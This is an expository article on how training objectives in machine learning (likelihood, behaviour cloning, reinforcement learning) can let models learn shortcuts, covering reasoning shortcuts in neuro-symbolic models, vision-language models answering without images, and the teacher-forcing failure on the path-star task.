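# How models trained to match target outputs can skip the task, and what reinforcement learning changes

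## Structured prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning: the basic ideas

Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to data instead of having someone write it by hand. In supervised learning, the most common form, each training example pairs an input with its correct output, called the target. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the targets. A matching output doesn't show how the model produced it. The model may have learned a shortcut, which gives correct outputs on the training data without doing the task in the intended way. In the extreme case, its outputs hardly depend on the input.

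In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model is not shown an answer to copy. This may remove the shortcut, depending on exactly what each kind of training scores, which is easiest to see in a very small case.

### A machine with a tape

Structured prediction deals with outputs that have many parts, such as a translated sentence, a parse tree, a program or a plan, rather than a single label such as "spam" or "not spam". According to *Maximum Entropy Discrimination Markov Networks* (2009), such an output is structured because the model has to decide each part in the context of the others. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) defines the problem formally. The output $y$ is made up of parts $(y_1, \dots, y_T)$, every possible output for an input $x$ has a cost,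 and the aim is to find a function $h$ from inputs to outputs that minimizes the expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[c_{h(x)}]$.

The loss is measured on the whole output, and only sometimes can it be split among the parts. If the task is to tag each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, the loss can be the number of wrong tags, so each tag adds either zero or one. In their Cambridge lecture *Incremental structured prediction*, Vlachos and Mishra point out that BLEU, a standard translation score based on overlapping phrases, can't be split among single words in this way.

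Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, built a machine that makes the remaining terms concrete. A neural network, the controller, reads one cell of an input tape at a time. At each step it can move the reading head, and it either writes one symbol on an output tape or writes nothing. One of its tasks was to reverse a sequence. Suppose the tape holds A B C and then an end marker, r. A correct run looks like this:

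| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | nothing | right |
| 2 | B | nothing | right |
| 3 | C | nothing | right |
| 4 | r | nothing | left |
| 5 | C | C | left |
| 6 | B | B | left |
| 7 | A | A | stops |

The input $x$ is the tape. The output $y$ is whatever ends up on the output tape, and the target $y^*$ is C B A. An observation $o_t$ is the single symbol the controller reads at step $t$. An action $a_t$ is its response, here a write and a move together. The whole run, all seven rows, is a trajectory $\tau$.

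A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each next action. It is written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network and $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the history so far. The policy needs the history because the controller reads the same C at steps 3 and 5 but has to do different things. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, fed the controller of a closely related machine its own actions from the previous step. That would be enough to tell the two steps apart here, because the last move was to the right in one case and to the left in the other. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) defines the policy in the same way for language models that use tools, with a goal stated in words at the start of the history.

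### Three training signals

The target in this example has three symbols, but the trajectory has seven decisions about writing and seven about moving. Training signals differ in how many of these decisions they apply to.

| Signal | Quantity to maximise | Data needed | Choices scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood of the target | $\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ | inputs with correct outputs | each symbol of the output, given the correct earlier ones |
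| Log-likelihood of an expert's actions | $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid h^*_t)$ | recordings of an expert's observations and actions | each write and each move, at the points the expert reached |
| Expected reward | $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$ | inputs and a way to score a run | everything the model itself did, but only through the score |

The first row rests on the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a sequence is a product with one factor for each part:

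$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the parts before part $t$. The rule is exact, and it lets a network that predicts one symbol at a time define a distribution over whole outputs. For example, a model that receives the entire tape at once might give C a probability of 0.9 as the first symbol, B 0.8 after C, and A 0.5 after C B. The target then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, whose natural logarithm is about −1.02, and training pushes the three factors towards 1.

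The formula in the table conditions on $y^*_{<t}$, the *correct* earlier symbols. This is called teacher forcing. When the model learns to predict the third symbol, for example, it receives the true first two, even if it would have predicted different ones. When the model is used, it conditions on its own earlier outputs instead. Vlachos and Mishra list this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the causes of errors that spread along a sequence.

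Likelihood training is popular because it is simple and takes little compute. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) explain in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* that the objective splits into separate terms and the model never has to generate anything during training. But the method treats all wrong outputs alike, so C B B, with one symbol wrong, counts as no better than B A B, with all three wrong.

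The second signal uses the same arithmetic on different data. Someone records an expert doing the task, and the model learns to predict the expert's action at each step. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. For the tape machine, every row of the table above, including the moves, becomes a training example. Zaremba and colleagues trained their controllers this way as a comparison, supplying the correct actions so that the controllers had to learn only the symbols.

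Behaviour cloning scores only agreement with the expert, so it can penalise actions that would have worked. When Zaremba and colleagues trained on reward instead, their machine found three paths of the reading head for adding two numbers, all of which gave correct sums. If it had been trained to clone an expert that used one of these paths, the other two would have counted as errors. For a program that only writes text, the first two signals are the same, because the next word is both part of the output and an action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the first stage of training a large language model, on text scraped from the web, as behaviour cloning.

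Expected reward can be computed without an expert, because the average is taken over trajectories the model itself produces, written $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ in the table and called on-policy data. Zaremba and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each correct symbol and 0 otherwise, and ended the run at the first wrong one. Their scorer still needed the target. Reinforcement learning can therefore use right answers, but the model receives them only as a score, which a family of methods called policy gradients can turn into changes in the network.

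Optimising reward directly is harder. Norouzi and colleagues give three reasons: the estimates are noisy, the samples come from a model that keeps changing, and good outputs are so rare that an untrained model may never sample one. They note that earlier attempts in structured prediction all started from a model already trained by likelihood.

In the simplest case, likelihood and reward are nearly the same thing. If the earlier model that sees the entire tape receives a reward of 1 for writing exactly C B A and 0 for anything else, its expected reward is the probability that it writes C B A, which is 0.36. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability, so both are highest when the model puts all its probability on the target.

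The two come apart when something lies between the input and the output that the target does not contain, as the head moves do. Zaremba and Sutskever put both into one objective:

$$\sum_{a_{1:n}} p_\theta(a_{1:n}) \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_{1:i}, a_{1:i}) \Big]$$

The bracket is the log-likelihood of the target symbols, given what the head has read and where it has been. The outer sum averages this over the sequences of actions the controller might take. Supervised training improves the predicted symbols, and reinforcement learning improves the actions, using the log-likelihood as the reward.

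### Is structured prediction a kind of reinforcement learning?

Structured prediction can be restated as reinforcement learning. The state is the input together with the parts of the output chosen so far, the action is the choice of the next part, and the reward is minus the cost of the finished output. A policy that maximises expected reward then minimises expected cost, which is the aim of structured prediction. Hal Daumé and colleagues had been making this case since 2005. Their algorithm Searn, the subject of the 2009 paper, builds an output one decision at a time with a learned classifier, which they call a policy because its decisions affect the inputs it receives later.

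Searn trains that policy by running it on a training example and trying every available action at each state it reaches. After each action, it completes the output (in the basic version by following the current policy) and measures the loss. It then scores each action by how much greater its loss is than that of the best alternative. This requires returning to the same partial output once for each action.

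In 2017 Daumé withdrew much of the claim because of this freedom. Once $x$ is fixed, the result of every choice in a structured prediction problem is known, and the program can undo any choice and, in principle, search the whole tree of possible outputs. An agent in the usual reinforcement learning problem cannot take an action back to see what another would have done. Daumé's example was semantic parsing, in which a model turns a question into a database query and a program checks the answer that the query returns. Researchers generate many candidate queries for each question and run them all, even though the task looks like acting for a reward.

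The qualification "in principle" matters a great deal here, as Daumé conceded. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ outputs of length ten, and structured prediction is difficult because a learner cannot visit them all. Plenty of reinforcement learning also takes place in simulators that can restart from any point. The useful distinction therefore seems to be whether a learner can rewind its environment, which does not match the division between the two fields.

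Answering a single question is a rewindable task for a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and each action is the next token, which is appended to the state. The only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) conclude that when the only reward comes at the end and training spreads it evenly over the tokens, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, in which the model sees a question, makes one choice (the entire answer) and receives a score. They analyse GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their scores. Without a penalty term, and assuming small updates, GRPO reduces to supervised training on the model's own answers,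 with correct ones weighted up and incorrect ones weighted down. The remaining elements of reinforcement learning are that the model generates the examples and a checker sorts them.

For models that use tools, Zhang and colleagues distinguish text, which doesn't change the outside world, from actions that fetch new information or alter something. An agent that has deleted a file may be unable to restore it. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) makes the same distinction for planning, because a program can explore alternatives freely only if the task lets it undo its actions.

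The tape machine falls between the two. Its environment is as predictable as any in structured prediction, and the trainer can rewind every run. But unlike an ordinary translation model, which is given its whole input, the controller sees only one cell at a time. It has to move the head to read the rest, and the target doesn't include those moves.

None of the three objectives includes a term for whether the model used its input. Suppose each tape holds three symbols drawn at random from an alphabet of two. A blind policy, whose outputs do not depend on the part of the input relevant to the task, can only guess. Under the scoring rule of Zaremba and colleagues, it scores ½ + ¼ + ⅛, or 0.875, on average, while a policy that reads the tape scores 3. The blind policy's log-likelihood is about −2.08, against 0 for a model that reads perfectly. Reward and likelihood therefore both favour reading.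 If instead every tape in the training data holds A B C, a policy that always makes the same seven moves and writes C B A gets the best possible score on all three objectives without using anything it reads. Most real tasks fall between these extremes, because part of the answer can be predicted without the relevant input. Which of these objectives makes a model use its input, and under what conditions?

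## Why a correct output does not show how it was produced

Training on outputs makes a model use its input only to the extent that ignoring or misreading the input would make some output worse. This follows from the form of the loss, which for a model $f$ and $n$ training examples is

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y^*_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far an output is from its target. The model enters the formula only through its outputs $f(x_i)$. If another model $g$ gives the same outputs on all the training inputs, then $L(g) = L(f)$, however differently the two arrive at them and however they behave on other inputs. A reward that depends only on the final output has the same limitation.

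Which procedure a network learns then depends on factors other than the loss, such as its architecture, its starting weights or a bias in the training algorithm towards simple functions. These factors often lead to the intended procedure. When they don't, more training on the same data won't correct the result.

An unintended procedure can be a blind policy, which ignores the relevant part of the input, or a wrong procedure, which uses it incorrectly. The tape machine that always writes C B A follows a blind policy. A spurious program, which gives the right answer but does not implement the instruction, is a wrong procedure written as code. A test that exposes a blind policy can miss a wrong procedure.

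### Adding two digits

Suppose a model sees two images of handwritten digits from 0 to 3 and is trained only on their sum, with no labels for the individual digits. Suppose also that every training pair sums to 3, so the pairs are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, in either order. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) opens with this example.

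Always answering 3 is perfect on these data. So is examining both images and reading each digit $d$ as $3-d$, because

$$(3-a) + (3-b) = 6 - (a+b) = 3.$$

Eight one-to-one readings fit. Each must assign the images of 0 and 3 two numbers that add up to 3, either 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order. It assigns the remaining two numbers to the images of 1 and 2, again in either order. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 readings, and only one of them is correct. No number of additional pairs that sum to 3 would rule out any of the other seven.

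Two extra examples remove them all:

| Training pairs | Always answer 3 | Read $d$ as $3-d$ | Swap 1 and 2 | One-to-one readings that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only pairs that sum to 3 | fits | fits | fits | 8 |
| The same, plus 0 + 0 = 0 | fails | fails | fits | 2 |
| The same, plus 1 + 1 = 2 | fails | fails | fails | 1 |

The pair of zeros forces the model to read 0 as 0, and therefore 3 as 3. The model can still swap 1 and 2, which have appeared only together, until the pair of ones rules that out.

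The last column assumes a model that reads each image separately, in the same way, and then adds the results. An unrestricted network could fit everything in the table with the rule "two zeros give 0, two ones give 2, anything else gives 3", and would then output 3 for 2 + 2. The amount of data needed to rule out a shortcut therefore depends on which procedures the model can learn.

### What ignoring the input costs

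Always answering 3 fails once the pair of zeros appears, but how much it loses depends on how often that pair appears. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, derive the cost for models that answer questions about images. Write $Q$ for the question, $V$ for the image and $A$ for the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher expected loss than the best model overall, and the difference is exactly

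$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V).$$

$H(A \mid Q)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and $H(A \mid Q,V)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after they also see the image. The difference, called conditional mutual information, is how much the image reduces that uncertainty on average.

In the digit task, the question never changes and the images determine the answer, so the extra loss from ignoring the images equals the uncertainty about the sum. This loss is zero if every pair sums to 3. If a fifth of the training pairs are two zeros and the rest sum to 3, it is 0.50 in natural-logarithm units. If only one pair in a hundred is two zeros, it falls to 0.056, and a policy that always answers 3 is right 99% of the time.

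Ahmed and colleagues conclude that further training, or more data of the same kind, cannot separate a model that uses its visual input from one that ignores it. This is strictly true only if ignoring the input adds nothing to the loss. If it does add to the loss, training favours using the input, and enough training might produce a model that does. But a small difference in loss gives only a weak training signal, and these models are built on language models that already predict many answers well from text, so they start out close to the solution that ignores visual input.

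The accuracy a model loses by ignoring images is an average over questions. A model can use the image for some questions and rely on the wording for others, and it loses no accuracy by ignoring the image when the wording is enough to determine the answer. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues examined, which ranged from chest X-rays to documents, access to the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

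### Reasoning shortcuts

A model that swaps 1 and 2 depends on the images as much as a correct model does, so this formula does not detect its error. The most developed theory of such errors comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network recognises concepts in the input, such as the digits in two images. A fixed rule, such as addition, then turns those concepts into a final answer, called the label. Developers usually have targets only for the label, because annotating every concept is expensive.

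Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but differs from the true distribution. A later survey, by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, restates the definition in terms of how a model maps true concepts to the ones it reads. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the model reads there, and $\beta$ the rule. When each input has one definite reading, $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if the network can learn it and

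$$\alpha \neq \mathrm{id} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for every } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G).$$

Here $\mathrm{id}$ is the correct reading, which leaves every concept unchanged, and $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ is the set of concept combinations that occur in training. Swapping 1 and 2 satisfies the definition on the first two rows of the table. It turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), and both pairs sum to 3.

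The 2023 paper's main example is a self-driving car that has to stop for pedestrians and red lights. Suppose its network classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should. Then someone installs the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency. On an emergency call, the ambulance does not stop for people in the road.

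More training data fixed the problem in the digit task, but it can't here, because the car makes the right decision for every combination of lights and pedestrians. Even a training set that covers every combination contains no example that the car gets wrong. With two yes-or-no concepts there are four combinations, and three of them mean "stop". A network can classify each of those three as any of the three without changing a decision, so there are 3³ = 27 ways to classify them, and 26 are wrong.

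According to the survey, labels generally cannot identify the concepts, even with unlimited data, if the rule gives the same label for two different combinations of concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping from inputs to concepts. This follows because a network that reports the second combination on inputs that show the first still predicts the same labels, so the likelihood does not change.

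### When labels are enough

Labels can identify the concepts if the rule, the training data and the network together allow only one reading of them. The simplest case is a rule that never gives two combinations of concepts the same label. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of yes-or-no concepts, each coded as 0 or 1. If the label is $2C_1 + C_2$, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a model that gets every label right must have read both concepts correctly. If the label is "at least one of the two is present", three of the combinations share a label, so a model can get every label right and still misread the concepts.

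Restricting how the network reads its input also rules out shortcuts. Take two bits and a label that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (the "exclusive or"). A network that can read the two bits jointly, without restriction, has 15 possible shortcuts. If it must read each bit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is to flip both bits.

Addition does better under this restriction because two images of the same digit give a different sum for each digit: 0, 2, 4 or 6. This is also why the pairs of zeros and ones were so useful. The survey reports a 2023 theorem for rules of this kind, with one reader applied to $k$ inputs. As the share of wrong labels goes to zero, the share of misread concepts must also go to zero, though possibly only as fast as the $k$-th root. With two digits, a model that gets 1% of sums wrong could therefore misread on the order of 10% of digits. The theorem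 doesn't cover exclusive or, because two zeros and two ones both give 0. It also requires the repeated digits to appear in training, and the original digit data lacked them.

Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts. The survey recommends combining sums with products, but neither operation depends on order, so a model that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20 for the pair (4, 5). The survey is therefore wrong to claim that the sum and product labels for the training pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) together leave only the correct reading. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger than the second would rule out the swap.

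The broadest guarantee in the survey covers all models, including those that hedge between readings. It assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that a model hedging between readings with different labels can't be fully confident of either label. Under these assumptions, if the correct reading is the only definite one that fits the training data, any model that reaches the maximum likelihood has learned the right concepts. The guarantee applies to a perfect optimum with unlimited data, and real training has neither.

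Someone who knows the rule and the combinations in the training data can check for shortcuts before training. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for alternative readings. They also proved that deciding whether any exist is, in general, as hard as a large class of problems that no known algorithm always solves quickly.

Most networks have no fixed rule, so they have to learn both how to read concepts from the input and what rule to apply to them. That leaves more room for error, as Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. In one example, the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the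 right answer on every training pair, but it gives −1, which is wrong, for an even digit followed by an odd one. In their experiments, remedies that work when the rule is fixed often failed to recover both the concepts and the rule.

### Taking the input away

Nobody can list every procedure that fits the training data of a large model that answers questions about images or video. But researchers can test a trained model for a blind policy, one that answers without using the image or video, by removing that input and measuring how accurate the model's answers still are.

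In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks, but not the videos. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 58.2% of the VideoMME questions correctly, where random choice would give 25%. On VideoMMMU it scored 61.1%, against 9.8% for random choice. The options often reveal the answer. One question from a training set asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, and the choices are into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter and into the wok.

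Zhang and colleagues put the share of questions that models can answer from text alone at 40 to 60%. This is somewhat too high, because it counts lucky guesses. If Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer some VideoMME questions from the text and guessed the rest at random from four options, it would need to answer about 44% without guessing to score 58.2%. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers filtered out questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, though later models can infer more from the same words.

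How well models answer questions about still images without seeing them seems to depend at least as much on the questions as on the models. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it. But in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which used questions designed to require the image, removing it cut the accuracy of six open-weight models to roughly 1–9%.

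A high score without the input proves that the questions can be answered without it, but not that the model answers them that way when it has the input. For example, a model might be able to guess that the oil goes into the wok, but still use the video when it has one.

An experiment on surgical images gets closer to what models do with the image in front of them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCheck*, trained a model on questions such as "What action is the bipolar performing?", where the bipolar is a surgical instrument. They then tested it in three ways:

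| Type of question | Image and instrument name | Name only | Image only, name replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What action is the instrument performing? | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| What is it acting on? | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

Removing the image lowered the model's score on actions by about seven points. Keeping the image but removing the instrument's name lowered it by almost fifty, even though the reworded questions still indicated the instrument in another way, such as with an arrow or a box. So the model relied mainly on the name, even when the image showed the instrument. Part of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar wording, since the model had trained only on questions with names in them. However, the rewording lowered scores much less on questions that asked the model to locate one anatomical structure relative to another. On those, it scored 20.3 with the image and the reworded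 question, and 11.1 with the original question and no image.

### What the test can miss

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, left the images out of six benchmarks without telling the models. Four frontier models of the time kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, and they often described the missing images in detail. These descriptions looked just like descriptions of real images, so a reader could not tell from the written reasoning that the images were missing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. Testing a model by telling it to guess can therefore underestimate its accuracy without the images.

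Removing only part of the input can leave enough for a model to do the task. POPE tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't in an image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE after the researchers deleted a random 75% of the image data passed to the language model. The researchers take this as a sign that the benchmark does not need vision, but the remaining quarter came from all over the image and may well be enough to tell whether there is a dog in it.

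A model can also learn to recognise the test. Ordinary training never includes a missing image, so the loss doesn't constrain what a model does without one. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or did not match the question, which cut the rate of unsupported answers from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped inventing answers for blank images altogether. Most of the remaining failures involved a real image of the right kind but the wrong instance, such as another patient's X-ray. For a model that has learned to refuse blank images, a similar but wrong image is therefore a harder test. Refusing a blank image doesn't show how the model uses an image it accepts.

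None of these tests would expose a wrong procedure. Suppose the model that swaps 1 and 2 is trained on equal numbers of the four pairs that sum to 3 and the pair of zeros. It is right every time with the images, but at best 80% of the time without them, by always answering 3. A correct model would show the same drop, so by this measure both use their input equally well. The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would also do much worse with its camera covered.

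A tester can catch a wrong procedure by finding inputs for which it gives a different answer from the intended one. Two images of a 1 are enough for the digit model, which answers 4. When the rule makes such inputs impossible, as it does for the car, the tester has to examine the concepts themselves, either by labelling some of them or by applying a new rule that treats them differently. The survey by Marconato and colleagues also describes a check that needs no concept labels, in which the tester trains several models and compares how they read the images. If the models agree on every answer but disagree about what is in the image, at least one has learned a shortcut. This check can miss a shortcut that all the models have learned, because their readings may then agree.

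## Teacher forcing: when the revealed answer replaces the problem

A model can also take a shortcut when the earlier parts of the answer, which teacher forcing reveals, are enough to predict the next part without the input. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes teacher forcing as the implicit standard for training large language models, starting with their first stage of training on raw text.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed how badly teacher forcing can fail on a path-finding problem that is easy for a person. Researchers have since used the same problem to test many other ways of training a model to look ahead.

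### The path-star task

A path-star graph consists of numbered nodes joined by arrows, with several separate arms running outward from one start node. The model receives the arrows in random order, along with the start node and a goal, the last node of one arm. It has to write out the arm that leads to the goal.

Suppose the start is 7 and there are two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→1→5→8. The goal is 8, and the model receives this list:

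9→4, 1→5, 7→3, 5→8, 7→1, 3→9

The target is 7 1 5 8. The simplest way to find it is to work back from the goal, 8. Only one arrow leads into 8, and it comes from 5. Only one leads into 5, and it comes from 1, which is next to the start, 7. Working forward is harder, because two arrows leave 7 and neither shows which arm ends at 8.

Teacher forcing turns the target into four separate predictions:

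| Node to predict | Answer revealed so far | What is enough to predict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | nothing | copy the start node |
| 1 | 7 | trace back from 8 to 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 7 1 | find the arrow that leaves 1 |
| 8 | 7 1 5 | find the arrow that leaves 5 |

The last two predictions each take a single lookup and don't require the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues and gave wrong answers when the trainer was away. In the path-star task, the correct earlier nodes are the cue, and they are missing when the model has to produce a path by itself.

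A model that has learned only the lookup can do no better than assign a probability of ½ each to 3 and 1 as the first node after the start. It then completes whichever arm it picked. Its log-likelihood on the target is ln ½, or about −0.69. With $d$ arms of any length, it is $-\ln d$.

This policy is blind to the goal, but unlike the shortcuts in the digit task, it doesn't fit the training data perfectly. Its log-likelihood is well below 0, the value a model would get by tracing the path correctly. The objective therefore favours the right procedure, so if a model doesn't learn that procedure, it must be hard to find.

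### Why one target may not be enough

To predict 1, the network has to trace the path back through 5 without writing out any intermediate steps. The targets 5 and 8 could have helped teach it those steps, but the network easily learns to predict them by forward lookup, and they then contribute almost nothing more to training. The network therefore has to learn the entire backward trace from a single target, the first node.

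Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this can make the problem exponentially hard. Suppose a network builds its procedure from $\ell$ steps and has a set $C$ of candidate operations for each step. One candidate might be "find this node in the list and output the symbol two places before it", and another might use three places. If a single wrong operation makes the final output arbitrary, a procedure with all but one step right scores no better than one with every step wrong. Training then gets no hint of which step to change, and a learner has to search through about

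$$|C|^{\ell}$$

combinations. With ten candidates per step, that is 10,000 combinations for four steps and ten billion for ten.

Bachmann and Nagarajan list several exceptions. Earlier training on worked solutions could point the network to the right operations. If there are few possible graphs compared with training examples, the network can memorise them. Very short paths leave little to search. A network biased towards using the same operation at every step has only $|C|$ possibilities to try.

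The last exception matters most for the path-star task, because the correct procedure repeats one operation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, normally has separate weights in each layer, so what it learns in one layer won't necessarily carry over to the next. But the exponential argument alone can't establish that this task is hard. Bachmann and Nagarajan also describe their case as conceptual and empirical, without a formal proof, so it depends heavily on the experiments.

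### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of its input. For each graph shape, they generated 200,000 training examples with node labels drawn at random from 100 numbers. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so the models didn't have to handle longer paths or more arms.

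On graphs with up to ten arms, the models fitted the training data perfectly, yet found the right path in new graphs only about as often as a random choice of arm would. The results for GPT-2 Large, in percent, include two other training methods:

| Arms | Nodes per path | Random choice | Teacher forcing | Answer hidden | Path reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
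| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

The small transformer and Mamba did no better under teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data, to see if they would learn the general method late, but none did. Perfect training accuracy with chance-level test accuracy suggests that the models had memorised the first node for each training graph.

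To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each model a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first node and let it continue. In the example above, a path to 8 could then begin with 7 3. With ten arms, the supplied node was wrong nine times out of ten. On graphs with two to ten arms, the models followed the supplied arm to its end 96–100% of the time, even though that end was usually not the stated goal.

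This result shows that the models ignored the goal after the first node. But a model that could find the first node might sensibly use the same lookup for the rest. The evidence that these models couldn't find it is their accuracy on the first node, which was about $1/d$. Small errors weren't accumulating along the path, since the small transformer completed paths of 40 nodes almost perfectly when given the correct first node.

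Bachmann and Nagarajan then removed the rest of the path from the target and trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node. It was right 50.2% of the time with two arms and 18.9% with five. So the first node is hard to learn alone. The cheat seems to interfere indirectly, by letting the model predict the later nodes without learning anything that could have made the first node easier.

### Hiding the answer and reversing it

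If the cheat depends on seeing the earlier nodes, hiding them should prevent it. In teacherless training, the target stays the same, but a row of identical placeholders $m$ replaces the revealed answer:

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, m_{<t})$$

In the example, the model now has to predict 5 without being given 1. The easiest way is to find the arrow that leads into 8. Once the network can do that internally, it can repeat the step to find 1, so learning to predict 5 helps it learn to predict 1. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that accuracy did rise first on the later nodes of the path, then on the earlier ones.

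Hiding the answer also makes training much harder. GPT-2 Large failed completely on paths of 20 nodes and on graphs with 20 arms. The small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph, and Mamba succeeded on none. In most of these failures, the models couldn't even fit the training examples. A teacherless model must work out and store the entire path before it writes the first node, with no easy lookup to start from.

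Reversing the target to 8 5 1 7 was more reliable. The model can then find each node after the goal with a single lookup from the one before it. The small transformer and Mamba scored at least 96% on graphs with two to ten arms, though both still failed with 20. This training uses ordinary teacher forcing, which reveals all the earlier nodes. Looking up each node from the previous one is a correct method when the path runs backward. Revealing part of the answer is therefore harmful only when it lets the model skip a step it needs to learn, as it does when the path runs forward.

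The same changes helped a small transformer learn to add three-digit numbers. It needed the fewest examples when it wrote the last digit of the sum first, more when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the answer, and the most under standard training. But reversal requires someone to know which order is easier, and many tasks have no such order.

### Is teacher forcing the cause?

Whether the model learns the task also depends on how the graph is presented. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with 11 runs per setting and then simplified the task. When the arrows within each arm stayed in order and the question came before the graph, the model succeeded in every run with two to five arms. This version is much easier because the model can find the goal in the list and count back a fixed number of places to the first node.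 When Frydenlund shuffled the individual arrows again, every run failed, even with the question first.

A model that could use both earlier and later parts of the sequence did much better on the shuffled version. It was trained on answers with some nodes hidden at random, and on several examples of each graph with different goals. The largest such model succeeded in at least 10 of 11 runs for each number of arms. Another design processed the graph in both directions but generated the path under ordinary teacher forcing, and it succeeded in a few runs. So teacher forcing doesn't rule out learning the task, although it makes success less likely.

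Part of the original result might have come from memorising a fixed set of graphs. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, ruled this out by generating new graphs throughout training, 100 million examples in all. Ordinary next-token training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes.

But several small changes made the task learnable, at least on small graphs. One was to hide some of the revealed nodes or replace them with random ones, and another was to vary the length of the arms. A third was to name any node on the correct arm as the goal during training, while still naming the end node in tests. In the example, a training question might ask for the arm that contains 5. The first node is then only one step back from 5, and a model that has learned this easier case can build on it when the question names 8.

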